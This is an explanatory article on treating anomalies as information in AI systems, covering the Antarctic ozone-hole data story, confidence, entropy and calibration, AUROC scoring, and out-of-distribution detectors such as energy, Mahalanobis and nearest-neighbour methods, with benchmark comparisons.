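# Treating Anomalies and Contradictory Outputs as Information: Uncertainty Signals and Out-of-Distribution Detection in AI Systems

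## What does it mean to treat an anomaly as information?

An AI system often shows signs of trouble before anyone has checked its answer. The input may be unlike anything in the training data, the system may spread its probability over several answers, or it may answer the same question in two incompatible ways. Researchers use such signs to compute a *signal*, a number derived from an input, an output or a model's internal state that should rise when failure is more likely. The system *flags* a case when the signal passes a chosen limit, and may then send the case to a person for review or withhold an answer, for example. Much of the work concerns *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, such as a photograph of an animal that belongs to none of a classifier's categories. Inputs from the same source as the training data are *in-distribution*.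 Researchers now apply these methods to image classifiers, robots, language models and the systems that monitor them.

Scientists had to decide what to do with odd readings long before machine learning, and one such decision has become a stock cautionary tale.

### The ozone readings

According to Richard McPeters, head of NASA's Ozone Processing Team, it is a myth that NASA could have discovered the Antarctic ozone hole but its software threw the evidence away. The mathematician Friedrich Pukelsheim recorded the story in a letter to the IMS Bulletin, *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). In this story, robust statistical procedures in the satellite code suppressed the unusually low readings, and NASA found them only after British and Japanese scientists had published. The website History of Information still describes the readings as "filtered out as errors".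 Some of Pukelsheim's colleagues had also heard the story, but none could supply any facts to support it, so he wrote to NASA. McPeters replied that the myth began when a colleague who had not been close to the work gave a wrong answer in a television interview.

The instrument, the Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer on the Nimbus-7 satellite, made about 50 million measurements a year. Transmission and other errors always spoiled a few, so the software screened the data. One screen flagged any ozone total below 180 Dobson units but kept the reading. (One Dobson unit corresponds to a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick.) Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain the technical reason for such limits in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. The algorithm inferred the total using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, whose totals ran from 200 to 650 units, and its results were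 unreliable far outside that range.

Accounts differ over when the team noticed the jump in flags. McPeters's 1990 letter gives July 1984, and Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know?*, gives August. The fullest chronology is by Bhartia and McPeters, who were both on the team. According to them, slow computers had delayed processing by about nine months, so the team did not process the October 1983 measurements until June 1984. The team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. It first suspected the satellite, which was well past its one-year design life, but quickly ruled that out. Then it looked for ground measurements to compare and found that the South Pole station had recorded about 300 units where the satellite showed fewer than 180.

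The South Pole figures were wrong because the operators had taken their readings at the wrong wavelengths, and the station's scientists later withdrew them. In October 1984 the station sent new data, which agreed with the satellite, and in December the NASA team submitted a conference abstract. In Prague in August 1985, the team showed its map of the ozone hole. By then Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) had reported the fall in springtime ozone from the British station at Halley Bay in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, published in May.

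Farman judged NASA more harshly. In an oral history interview, which a reader quotes beneath Schmidt's article, he said that the software had flagged something like 70 per cent of the October data and that "no-one was looking at it", though he granted that NASA had deleted nothing. The December 1984 abstract counts against his claim that no one was looking, since it predates the British paper by five months. Schmidt concludes that poor communication between groups slowed everybody down, and there is good evidence for that. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, who co-wrote the British paper, had written to NASA to ask whether satellites confirmed his low readings, but the letter went to a centre that flew balloons and rockets.

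In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls an earlier hint that led nowhere. In 1978, as a young programmer on the ozone team, he plotted where the algorithm had failed on data from 1970 and 1971, and the failures clustered over the Antarctic. The senior scientists discussed this for most of an hour, then let him finish his presentation without resolving it. Kleespies was writing 37 years later, and nobody can say what a closer look would have found. Bhartia and McPeters do confirm that the 1970 instrument occasionally measured very low ozone values over the Antarctic and that nobody knew whether to believe them.

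Treating an anomaly as information means recording it, asking why it occurred and acting on what one finds. The NASA team recorded the flags automatically, asked about them within days and acted months later. Kleespies's seniors took the first two steps. People can lose the information by deleting the anomaly, as the popular story accuses NASA of doing. Averaging can also hide it, since nine readings of 300 and one of 150 have an unremarkable mean of 285. Similarly, someone can sample ten answers from a language model and report the majority answer without mentioning that two disagreed. Developers can also adjust a model until the strange output stops appearing. The model may then have learned the right answer, or it may just give the wrong one with no sign of uncertainty.

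The flagged satellite readings were also correct, within modest error, while the unflagged ground readings were wrong by a factor of about two. Nobody flagged the ground readings because everyone expected a total of 300 units. A flag means that a case needs explaining, not necessarily that it is an error, and a false number can go unnoticed if it looks ordinary.

### Unfamiliar inputs, low confidence and contradictions

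The 180-unit screen was in effect a crude detector of *unfamiliar input*, since it responded when the atmosphere lay outside the profiles built into the algorithm. The disagreement between the satellite and the ground station was a case of *contradictory outputs*. AI systems offer a third signal, the *low-confidence output*, in which the model assigns a low probability to its own answer. Each signal can reveal something that the others cannot, and each will miss some cases no matter how well it is engineered.

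A detector of unfamiliar input can reveal that a system is working outside the conditions in which it was tested, but not that its answer is wrong. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) makes this point mathematically. The best possible score for telling out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from in-distribution ones is the density of the OOD source at the input divided by the density of the training source there. This ratio includes neither the correct answer nor the model's answer, so even a perfect detector of this kind would flag unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well and pass familiar ones that it gets wrong.

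Low confidence can mean that several answers fit the question, or that the model never learned which one does. This signal is limited because the same model produces both the answer and the confidence estimate. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes classifiers that "fail silently" by giving high probabilities to badly wrong answers. A confidence threshold can't catch these *confident errors* without also rejecting many correct answers.

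When two answers contradict each other, at least one is false, and we can know this without knowing the correct answer. The contradiction does not show which answer is false, however, and the NASA team spent months doubting the better instrument. Agreement does not prove much either, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time (a self-consistent error). Answers can also differ without contradicting each other, as two good summaries of a novel do.

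Paplhám and colleagues use a toy prediction problem to show how much the aims can differ. They knew the true curve, the noise and the density of training data at every point. In one region the curve oscillated fast and the model followed it badly, another region had hardly any training data, and a third had heavy noise. The ideal OOD score rejected the region with little data. The ideal score for keeping total error low rejected the noisy region, and the ideal score for *regret*, the part of the error that a perfect predictor would avoid, rejected the region where the model followed the curve badly. They also ranked fourteen practical methods on a set of small photographs, and the ranking by OOD detection barely correlated with the ranking by regret (0.18 for similar-looking OOD images and 0.04 for very different ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings). They conclude that anyone who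 proposes a signal should first name the decision it is meant to support.

One practical response is to check both whether the input is familiar and whether the predicted label deserves trust. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, describe a classifier that scores each separately and accepts an answer only if both scores pass their limits. They also show how relying on one score can mislead a developer. They trained the same network in two ways, and the version that was better at spotting unfamiliar images was worse at ranking its own mistakes on familiar ones.

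### Where confidence comes from

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers. The list from an inner layer, often the last one before the output, is a *feature vector*, a compact description of the input in the network's own terms. Many detectors of unfamiliar input work from it. From the feature vector a classifier computes one raw score for each possible answer, and these scores are the *logits*. The *softmax* function then converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

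p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0.1, for instance, become probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Most papers call the largest probability the model's *confidence*. Because the exponential function grows so fast, small changes in the logits can change the confidence a great deal. If the first logit rises from 2 to 3, the confidence rises from 0.66 to 0.84. Hendrycks and Gimpel give this sensitivity as one reason wrong answers so often have high probabilities. A language model does the same calculation for every word or piece of a word it writes, with one logit for each entry in its vocabulary.

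Confidence looks only at the top answer. *Entropy* measures how widely the probability spreads over all of them:

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the maximum for three answers is 1.10. The first set of probabilities above has an entropy of 0.85, which falls to 0.54 after the top logit rises.

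High entropy can come from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which lies in the question or the data, or from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from what the learner does not know. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might put the odds at even in both cases, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, while nothing could tell them the result of the flip in advance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in language tasks, an ambiguous phrase produces aleatoric uncertainty, and a model that has seen mostly English has high epistemic uncertainty in a language with little training text.

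The entropy of a single prediction is the same for the coin and for the word, so it cannot distinguish them. A standard remedy is to compare several models that all fit the training data. The entropy of their averaged prediction can be split into two parts. The average of their separate entropies counts as aleatoric, and the remainder, which measures how much the models disagree, counts as epistemic. If two models both give the coin even odds, the total is 0.69, and all of it is aleatoric. If one model is certain that "kichwa" means head and the other is certain that it means tail, the averaged prediction is again even and the total is again 0.69, but all of it is epistemic.

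Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate in practice than in the arithmetic. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Position* that another school of thought assigns the second case almost no epistemic uncertainty, since the learner has already narrowed the field to two candidate models. They also cite experiments in which the rank correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.8 to 0.999. Paplhám and colleagues are less troubled by this. They computed reference values for both quantities on images that had each been labelled by about fifty people, and those values also correlated, at 0.87, because images that confuse people also tend to be the ones that models get wrong. The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy, because more training data will not make an ambiguous question clear, but asking the user a clarifying question might. However, a number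 labelled "epistemic" means little unless one knows which formula produced it.

A model is *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. For example, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 gets 80 of them right (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more predictions. Guo and colleagues found that a small network of an older design was close to calibrated, while a much deeper and more accurate one was substantially overconfident.

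Whether a model's confidence is calibrated is a separate question from whether it helps to find mistakes. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time and reports 0.8 for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help to find the mistakes. Halving every confidence that a calibrated model reports makes the numbers wrong but keeps the answers in the same order, so the confidences are just as useful for finding mistakes. A model can also be highly confident in its wrong answers and still generally rank them below its right ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier of handwritten digits gave its wrong answers an average confidence of 86 per cent, but its right answers nearly always scored higher.

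### How to score a signal

A signal becomes a flag only when someone sets a *threshold*, the value above which the system treats a case differently. Three ratios describe how well the flags match the failures. *Recall* is the share of failures that the system flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of sound cases that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are failures.

For example, the signal might score two wrong answers 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

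| Threshold | Flagged scores | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| 0.45 | 0.9, 0.5 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.35 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Results vary with the threshold, so researchers usually report a figure that does not depend on it. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the area under a plot of recall against false positive rate over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher signal than a randomly chosen success, with ties counted as half. In the five-answer example, the two wrong answers and three right ones form six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 has a higher signal than all three right answers, and the wrong answer at 0.4 is above the right answers at 0.3 and 0.1 but below the one at 0.5. Five of the six pairs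 are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A coin toss would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect signal scores 1.

The word "failure" in that definition means different things in different papers. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) counts an incorrect answer from a language model as a failure, while papers on OOD detection compute the same statistic with OOD inputs instead of failures. An AUROC of 0.95 for recognising OOD images is therefore no evidence that the signal finds wrong answers. It also matters whether a signal was tested on the same data used to tune it. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tests whether confidence, and instability under small changes to the image, can warn of errors. Its researchers set a good example by fitting their combined scores on 3,080 patients and then measuring them on 3,081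 others and at outside hospitals.

AUROC also does not reflect how rare failures are. If the signal in the table kept its recall of 1 and its false positive rate of one third on 1,000 answers, of which 10 were wrong, it would flag all 10 wrong answers and 330 right ones. Fewer than 3 in 100 flags would mark a wrong answer, but the AUROC would be unchanged. For example, the digit classifier erred on 1.7 per cent of its test images, and its confidence separated errors from successes with an AUROC of 0.97, but its precision in detecting errors, averaged over all levels of recall, was only 48 per cent.

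So an AUROC measures only whether a proposed signal picks out failures at all. The number of false alarms depends on the threshold and on how common failures are where people will use the signal. The failures it misses are the hardest to identify because nobody has a reason to look at unflagged cases, and recall remains unknown until somebody checks a sample of them by other means.

The ozone screen had misses of this sort. Bhartia told NASA's Kathryn Hansen (2012, *Discovering the ozone hole*) that there had been hints of the hole in the data as early as 1981, but McPeters's letter names 1983 as the first year in which ozone fell below the limit of 180 units. In the years between, the layer thinned without triggering the screen. Shanklin found the decline by plotting the lowest springtime value at Halley Bay for each year, and that plot convinced Farman.

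## How can a system tell that an input is unlike its training data?

A limit of 180 Dobson units could flag unusual ozone readings because each reading is a single number and people knew its usual range. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and it can show something new to a classifier even when each number is within its usual range. A detector of unfamiliar input has to combine these numbers into one signal that rises as the input becomes less like the training data. Researchers have built such signals from a classifier's probabilities, logits and feature vectors, and from separate models of the training data. They can also retrain the classifier on examples it should treat as unfamiliar.

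### Confidence and energy

The simplest detector, a baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, reuses the classifier's confidence. The signal is

S(x) = 1 − max_i p_i(x)

A classifier's confidence can help detect unfamiliar inputs, and using it requires only the classifier's output, with no training data or retraining. One classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91 per cent, but its confidence in real digits was usually higher still, and the signal separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90. The separation shrinks as the unfamiliar inputs become more like the training data. For a network that labelled parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets and only 0.61 on weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

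Softmax depends only on the differences between logits and discards their overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a signal that keeps the level, the *energy*:

E(x) = −log Σ_i exp(z_i)

Higher energy means a less familiar input. When one logit is much larger than the rest, the energy is close to the negative of that logit.

Suppose a classifier with three categories produces the logits (5, 1, 0) for image A and (1, −3, −4) for image B. For image A, the exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 152.1. The confidence is 148.4/152.1, or 0.976, and the energy is −log 152.1, or −5.02. For image B, the exponentials are 2.718, 0.050 and 0.018, which sum to 2.786. The confidence is again 0.976, but the energy is −1.02. No confidence threshold can separate the two images, but an energy threshold of −3 would flag B and pass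 A.

Image B's logits are simply image A's with 4 subtracted from each. Liu and colleagues show why this leaves the confidence unchanged:

log max_i p_i = E(x) + max_i z_i

The right-hand side is −5.02 + 5 for image A and −1.02 + 1 for image B. Both equal −0.02, so the level cancels out. The paper also gives a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories such as birds and trucks. The network gave a familiar photograph and a photograph of a house number similar confidences, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

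It is less clear why the level of the logits should be related to familiarity. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of the training data. Their argument has a gap, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, and adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy without changing any probability. Images A and B would have the same loss. The loss therefore doesn't determine the level, and whether energy helps has to be tested by experiment. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) offers some evidence that it does. It found that feature vectors tend to be longer for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, and longer feature vectors tend to produce larger logits.

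Liu and colleagues compared the confidence and energy signals on six collections of unfamiliar images, with the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. On average, confidence accepted 51 per cent of the unfamiliar images and energy accepted 33 per cent, a useful improvement. The improvement over all thresholds was small, with average AUROC rising from 0.909 to 0.919, and confidence had the higher AUROC on two of the six collections.

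### Distances between feature vectors

The logits of a ten-category classifier are only ten numbers, while the feature vector behind them may have hundreds. Two very different feature vectors can lead to the same logits, so some detectors compare the feature vectors directly. The best-known method comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. One first runs the training images through the finished classifier, records each feature vector f(x), and computes the average vector μ_c for each category c. Next one computes a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far the vectors scatter around their category averages in each direction. For a new input, the signal is the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the closest category:

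M(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to distance in directions where the training data vary little. Suppose a category is centred at (0, 0) and its vectors have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, with no correlation between them. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the centre by ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16, so they lie one and four standard deviations from the centre. If the vectors follow a bell curve, about a third of familiar inputs lie at least as far out as (2, 0) along the first axis, and about one in 16,000 lies at least as far out as (0, 2) along the second.

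The method needs access to the inner layers and one pass over the training data, but no retraining. It assumes that every category forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues support this assumption by showing that such clouds would produce exactly the probabilities of a softmax classifier. This does not prove the assumption, so they also tested it by assigning each image to the category with the nearest centre, and found this about as accurate as the classifier itself.

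Lee and colleagues got their best results by combining the distances from several layers in a weighted sum and nudging each input slightly towards its nearest centre before measuring. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of it, confidence detected 32 per cent of house-number photographs and the plain distance detected 55 per cent. Combining layers raised this to 91 per cent, and adding the nudge raised it to 96 per cent. The layer weights have to be chosen, however, and Lee and colleagues fitted them on a validation set.

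A category need not form one cloud. Suppose half the training vectors for "boat" lie near (−3, 0), because they show sailing boats, and half lie near (3, 0), because they show ferries. The average is then (0, 0), where there are no boats at all, but a new input that lands there has a Mahalanobis distance of zero. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids the problem by making no assumption about shape. The method rescales every training feature vector to length one and stores it. It rescales the new input's vector in the same way, giving z, and finds the stored vector z_(k) that is the k-th closest. The signal is the distance between them:

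r_k(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

Measuring the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour rather than the closest keeps one stray training image from making a strange input look familiar. The system must store the training vectors and search them for each new input, but modern approximate search takes only milliseconds even for billions of images.

### Likelihood, and why it can mislead

Another approach leaves the classifier aside and uses a *generative model*, a model that learns to produce data like its training data. Many generative models can also compute a likelihood p(x) for any input, and the natural signal is −log p(x). For text the usual version is *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a language model finds each token (a word or piece of a word) given those before it:

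perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ_t log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_(t−1)) )

If a model gave the four tokens of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the perplexity would be 2.8, about the same as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step. Using perplexity to detect unfamiliar inputs requires no labels, only a generative model of the familiar data.

Likelihood can be a misleading measure of how unfamiliar an input is, though it seems a natural one. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, observed that leading generative models trained on CIFAR-10 may give images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs. Liu and colleagues cite the unreliability of generative models as a reason to use a classifier instead.

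Even a perfectly trained model can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. For example, suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a training image varies independently around zero with a variance of 1, and a model has learned this distribution exactly. Unfamiliar images with lower contrast might have the same distribution except for a variance of 0.25. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of a number x under this model is −x²/2, which averages −0.5 for the familiar images and −0.125 for the unfamiliar ones. The difference is 0.375 per number, or 1,152 over the whole image, so the model assigns a typical unfamiliar image a likelihood e^1152 times that of a typical familiar one.

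An input can have a high likelihood even though inputs like it are rare. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but nobody would expect to see it, because vastly more sequences have about 600 heads. Similarly, each low-contrast image has a high likelihood, but such images make up so small a part of the space of possible images that the training source almost never produces one.

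The ideal OOD score that Paplhám and colleagues derived does not have this problem. It divides the density of the unfamiliar source by the density of the training source, and in the example its logarithm averages +0.32 per number for the unfamiliar images and −0.81 for the familiar ones. But computing it requires knowing where the unfamiliar images come from, and a plain likelihood gives only the denominator. Flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones would catch the low-contrast images, but not unfamiliar images with ordinary likelihoods.

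Neighbouring pixels in real images also resemble each other, so a generative model can gain much of its likelihood by predicting each pixel from those nearby, whatever the picture shows. A house number on an evenly painted wall is therefore easier to predict than a bird among leaves. Similarly, a page of text that repeats one word has a very low perplexity once the pattern is established, although hardly any ordinary page looks like that.

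### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

The detectors described so far leave the classifier as it is. In *Outlier Exposure*, the remedy that Hendrycks and colleagues applied to the likelihood problem among others, developers train the model on a second collection of inputs that belong to none of its categories. For a classifier with K categories, the loss becomes

L = average over labelled inputs of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σ_i log p_i(x)]

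The first term is smaller when the network gives the correct category y a higher probability, the second is smaller when the network's probabilities on the outliers are closer to equal, and λ sets the balance between them. With three categories, the second term is smallest, at 1.10, when each gets one third. For an outlier with the logits (5, 1, 0) it would be 3.02, so training would push the network away from that answer. At test time, the confidence signal works as before.

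Liu and colleagues trained on energy instead. Their added loss penalises familiar inputs whose energy is above one limit, m_in, and outliers whose energy is below another, m_out:

(max(0, E(x_in) − m_in))² + (max(0, m_out − E(x_out)))²

This also fills the gap in their argument about ordinary training, because the loss now depends on the level of the logits. In their tests, with the threshold again set to accept 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, a network trained with Outlier Exposure accepted 8.5 per cent of unfamiliar images, and one trained on energy accepted 3.3 per cent.

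This approach requires more than any other detector described here, because the network must be retrained with outliers that resemble what the system will meet. Finding those outliers is harder than retraining, since nobody knows in advance what will turn up. Wang and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure raised the average AUROC of the confidence signal from 0.93 to 0.99 on six small-image tests. They also ran tests built largely on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and on finely divided categories such as bird species. On these, a network with ordinary training averaged 0.83 using its largest logit as the signal, while a network trained with photographs of places as outliers averaged 0.79. Outliers from a general photo collection gave even worse results. By measuring distances between feature vectors, they traced much of the earlier success to overlap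 between the training outliers and the unfamiliar test images.

### How the detectors compare

Results from separate papers are hard to compare, partly because they use different test images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) put 40 methods through one standard test. It used four sets of familiar images (CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-category subset of ImageNet) and removed OOD images that overlapped with the familiar categories. The OOD images used for training, tuning and the final test came from different categories, so that a method could not succeed by having already seen the test categories. The benchmark also dropped some popular collections, including a resized set of room and building photographs, one of the six Liu and colleagues used, because resizing had left visible artefacts that made detection trivial.

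The benchmark separates *near-OOD* images, which are hard to tell from the familiar ones, from *far-OOD* images, which are easier. For CIFAR-10, near-OOD images show other everyday objects, and far-OOD images include digits, textures and landscapes. ImageNet is too varied to divide the images by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the collections by how well detectors did on them. Near-OOD images are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet partly because of how the groups were defined.

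*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) is a medical counterpart, with 14 datasets and 24 detectors that work on already trained classifiers. Its three classifiers recognise dividing cells in tumour slides, surgical instruments in videos of gall-bladder operations, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The table compares the two benchmarks. ASH, one of the strongest methods on ImageNet, removes most of the activity in a late layer, adjusts what is left and then computes the energy.

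| Signal | Computed from | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD | Medical average, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | probabilities | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Energy | logits | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| ASH | trimmed features, then logits | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Nearest neighbour | features | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | features | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
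| Mahalanobis, several layers | features | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

No detector is best on every benchmark. ASH leads these six on ImageNet but is near the bottom on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis distance over several layers does no better than chance on ImageNet's near-OOD images, yet it is by far the best method on medical images. Outlier Exposure scored 0.95 on CIFAR-10's near-OOD images, where the best score in the table is 0.91, but Zhang and colleagues did not run it on the full ImageNet because they could not easily find outliers that did not overlap with the test images. On CIFAR-100, it led on near-OOD images, some of which resembled its training outliers, but did worse than several other methods on far-OOD images.

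Gutbrod and colleagues found that the winning medical method separated tumour slides almost perfectly when the tumour type, species, scanner and laboratory had all changed, but did much worse when only the tumour type had changed. The method uses early layers, which respond to edges and colours, so it seems to have been detecting the equipment more than the disease. They also fitted its layer weights on held-out images from the same near-OOD collections that supplied the test images. Such a detector might suit a hospital that needs to know whether a scanner has changed, but the hospital should not expect it to score 0.96 on a kind of change that was not sampled beforehand.

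Confidence and energy failed in a more worrying way. When the instrument classifier labelled familiar images as a grasper, a tool for holding tissue, its confidence averaged 79 per cent. On video of robotic instruments it had never seen, its confidence in the same label averaged 94 per cent. Signals based on probabilities or logits had an average AUROC of 0.34 on that video, so they usually ranked the strange instruments as more familiar than the known ones. According to the supplement to *OpenMIBOOD*, such signals averaged 0.52 over all the brain-scan tests, against 0.92 for signals that use features alone. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images, which vary less than everyday photographs and fall into few categories, may produce tighter clusters of feature vectors that suit distance methods, but they leave that explanation for others to test.

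The best detector for a network can also depend on how the network was trained. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, isolated this effect by varying only the training recipe and keeping the architecture (ResNet-50, a widely used image network) and training set (ImageNet) fixed. They tested 21 detectors on 56 models, using eight sets of unfamiliar images that ranged from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and artificial patterns.

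Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers were better at detecting unfamiliar images only up to the accuracy of the standard model, 76 per cent. Beyond that point detection got worse as accuracy rose, contrary to what many researchers had assumed. The average decline was small (a rank correlation of −0.08), but it was pronounced for some of the detectors that perform best on the standard model. A likely cause is a group of training recipes that improve accuracy by discouraging extreme outputs. One of them, Mixup, trains the network on blends of two images with blended labels. When Wang and colleagues added Mixup to a small network, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.5 to 95.8 per cent, but the average AUROC of the energy signal fell from 0.95 to 0.83. Other ways of altering training images can help. Zhang and colleagues found that a recipe called AugMix raised the AUROC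 of the ASH detector from 0.78 to 0.82 on ImageNet's near-OOD images.

Krumpl and colleagues also found that the type of unfamiliar image accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in AUROC. The particular pairing of detector and model accounted for 21 per cent, far more than the choice of detector or model alone. SCALE, a relative of ASH, had the best average rank but came about fifth of 21 on a typical model. Tests on a single model, which had been the norm, can therefore give quite misleading rankings.

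Krumpl and colleagues then checked whether the detectors were just picking out images that the classifier found difficult. The confidence signal separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.91, but from misclassified familiar ones with only 0.68. GRAM, which checks patterns of joint activity across many layers, scored 0.90 in both cases. It was no better than chance at finding the classifier's mistakes on familiar images, so it measures something close to unfamiliarity alone. For models with elaborate training recipes, they recommend GRAM, nearest-neighbour distance and similar methods that do not depend on the size of the activations.

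Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, looked for a way to choose a detector in advance. They compared 20 signals on two kinds of network, a convolutional one (which builds up an image from small patches) and a vision transformer (which relates all parts of an image to each other). For each setting, they listed the signals that were statistically tied for best. On the convolutional network, energy and the largest logit led for near-OOD images, while signals based on angles and distances led as the images became less like the training data. On the transformer, most of the leading signals measured the error in reconstructing the feature vector from a few main directions in the training data. Changing the training loss also changed the list, and one loss moved the Mahalanobis distance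 into the leading group for far-OOD images.

Their explanation is that the arrangement of the feature vectors determines which signal will work. Late in training, vectors from the same category tend to collapse towards a single point, and the points for different categories spread out evenly. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how far this had gone in each network and trained a simple model to predict a shortlist of detectors from the measurements, without testing the new network on unfamiliar images. They fitted the model on one convolutional architecture and tried it on another. Compared with always using the best single detector, the shortlist cut the shortfall from the ideal choice by 51 per cent for near-OOD images and 84 per cent for far-OOD ones. Both figures assume that the user picks the best detector on the shortlist, which usually had four to six entries. They used only small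 images and have not tested whether the predictions carry over from a convolutional network to a transformer, where the leading detectors were different.

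## Does an unfamiliar input mean a wrong answer?

A model often gets an unfamiliar input wrong, but not always, and it can get a familiar one wrong too. People who rely on a classifier usually care whether its answer is right, and the AUROCs in the comparison above do not measure that.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary classifier that sorts photographs into apes and bears. It can face four cases, and even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs handles two of them badly.

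| Input | Answer | Example | What a perfect detector of unfamiliarity does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | An ape of a breed in the training data, labelled "ape" | Accepts a right answer |
| Familiar | Wrong | Another ape of that breed, labelled "bear" | Accepts a wrong answer |
| Unfamiliar | Right | An ape of a breed missing from the training data, labelled "ape" | Flags a right answer |
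| Unfamiliar | Wrong | A meerkat, labelled "bear" | Flags a wrong answer |

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) explain in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that accepting a wrong answer makes a system less safe, while flagging a right one makes it less useful.

### Changed appearance and unseen classes

The third row arises only with some kinds of unfamiliar input. In a *covariate shift*, the input looks different from the training data but one of the classifier's labels still fits, as when a photograph is too bright or a scan comes from a different machine. The classifier may still answer correctly, so a correct flag doesn't always mark an error. In a *semantic shift*, the input belongs to a class that was not in the training data, like the meerkat. None of the labels fits, so any answer is wrong and a correct flag always marks an error.

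Guérin and colleagues gradually brightened CIFAR-10 photographs. At one fairly mild setting, their network's accuracy had dropped by about 13 per cent, but it still labelled more than 80 per cent of the photographs correctly. A detector that flagged all of them would discard at least four right answers for every wrong one. It is also unclear at what brightness a photograph becomes unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues cite evidence that even ordinary test images lie outside the region that the training images span, so anyone building an out-of-distribution (OOD) test has to choose the boundary. Calling a whole set of images OOD when accuracy on it falls below some level would be unambiguous, but it would not show which individual images to reject.

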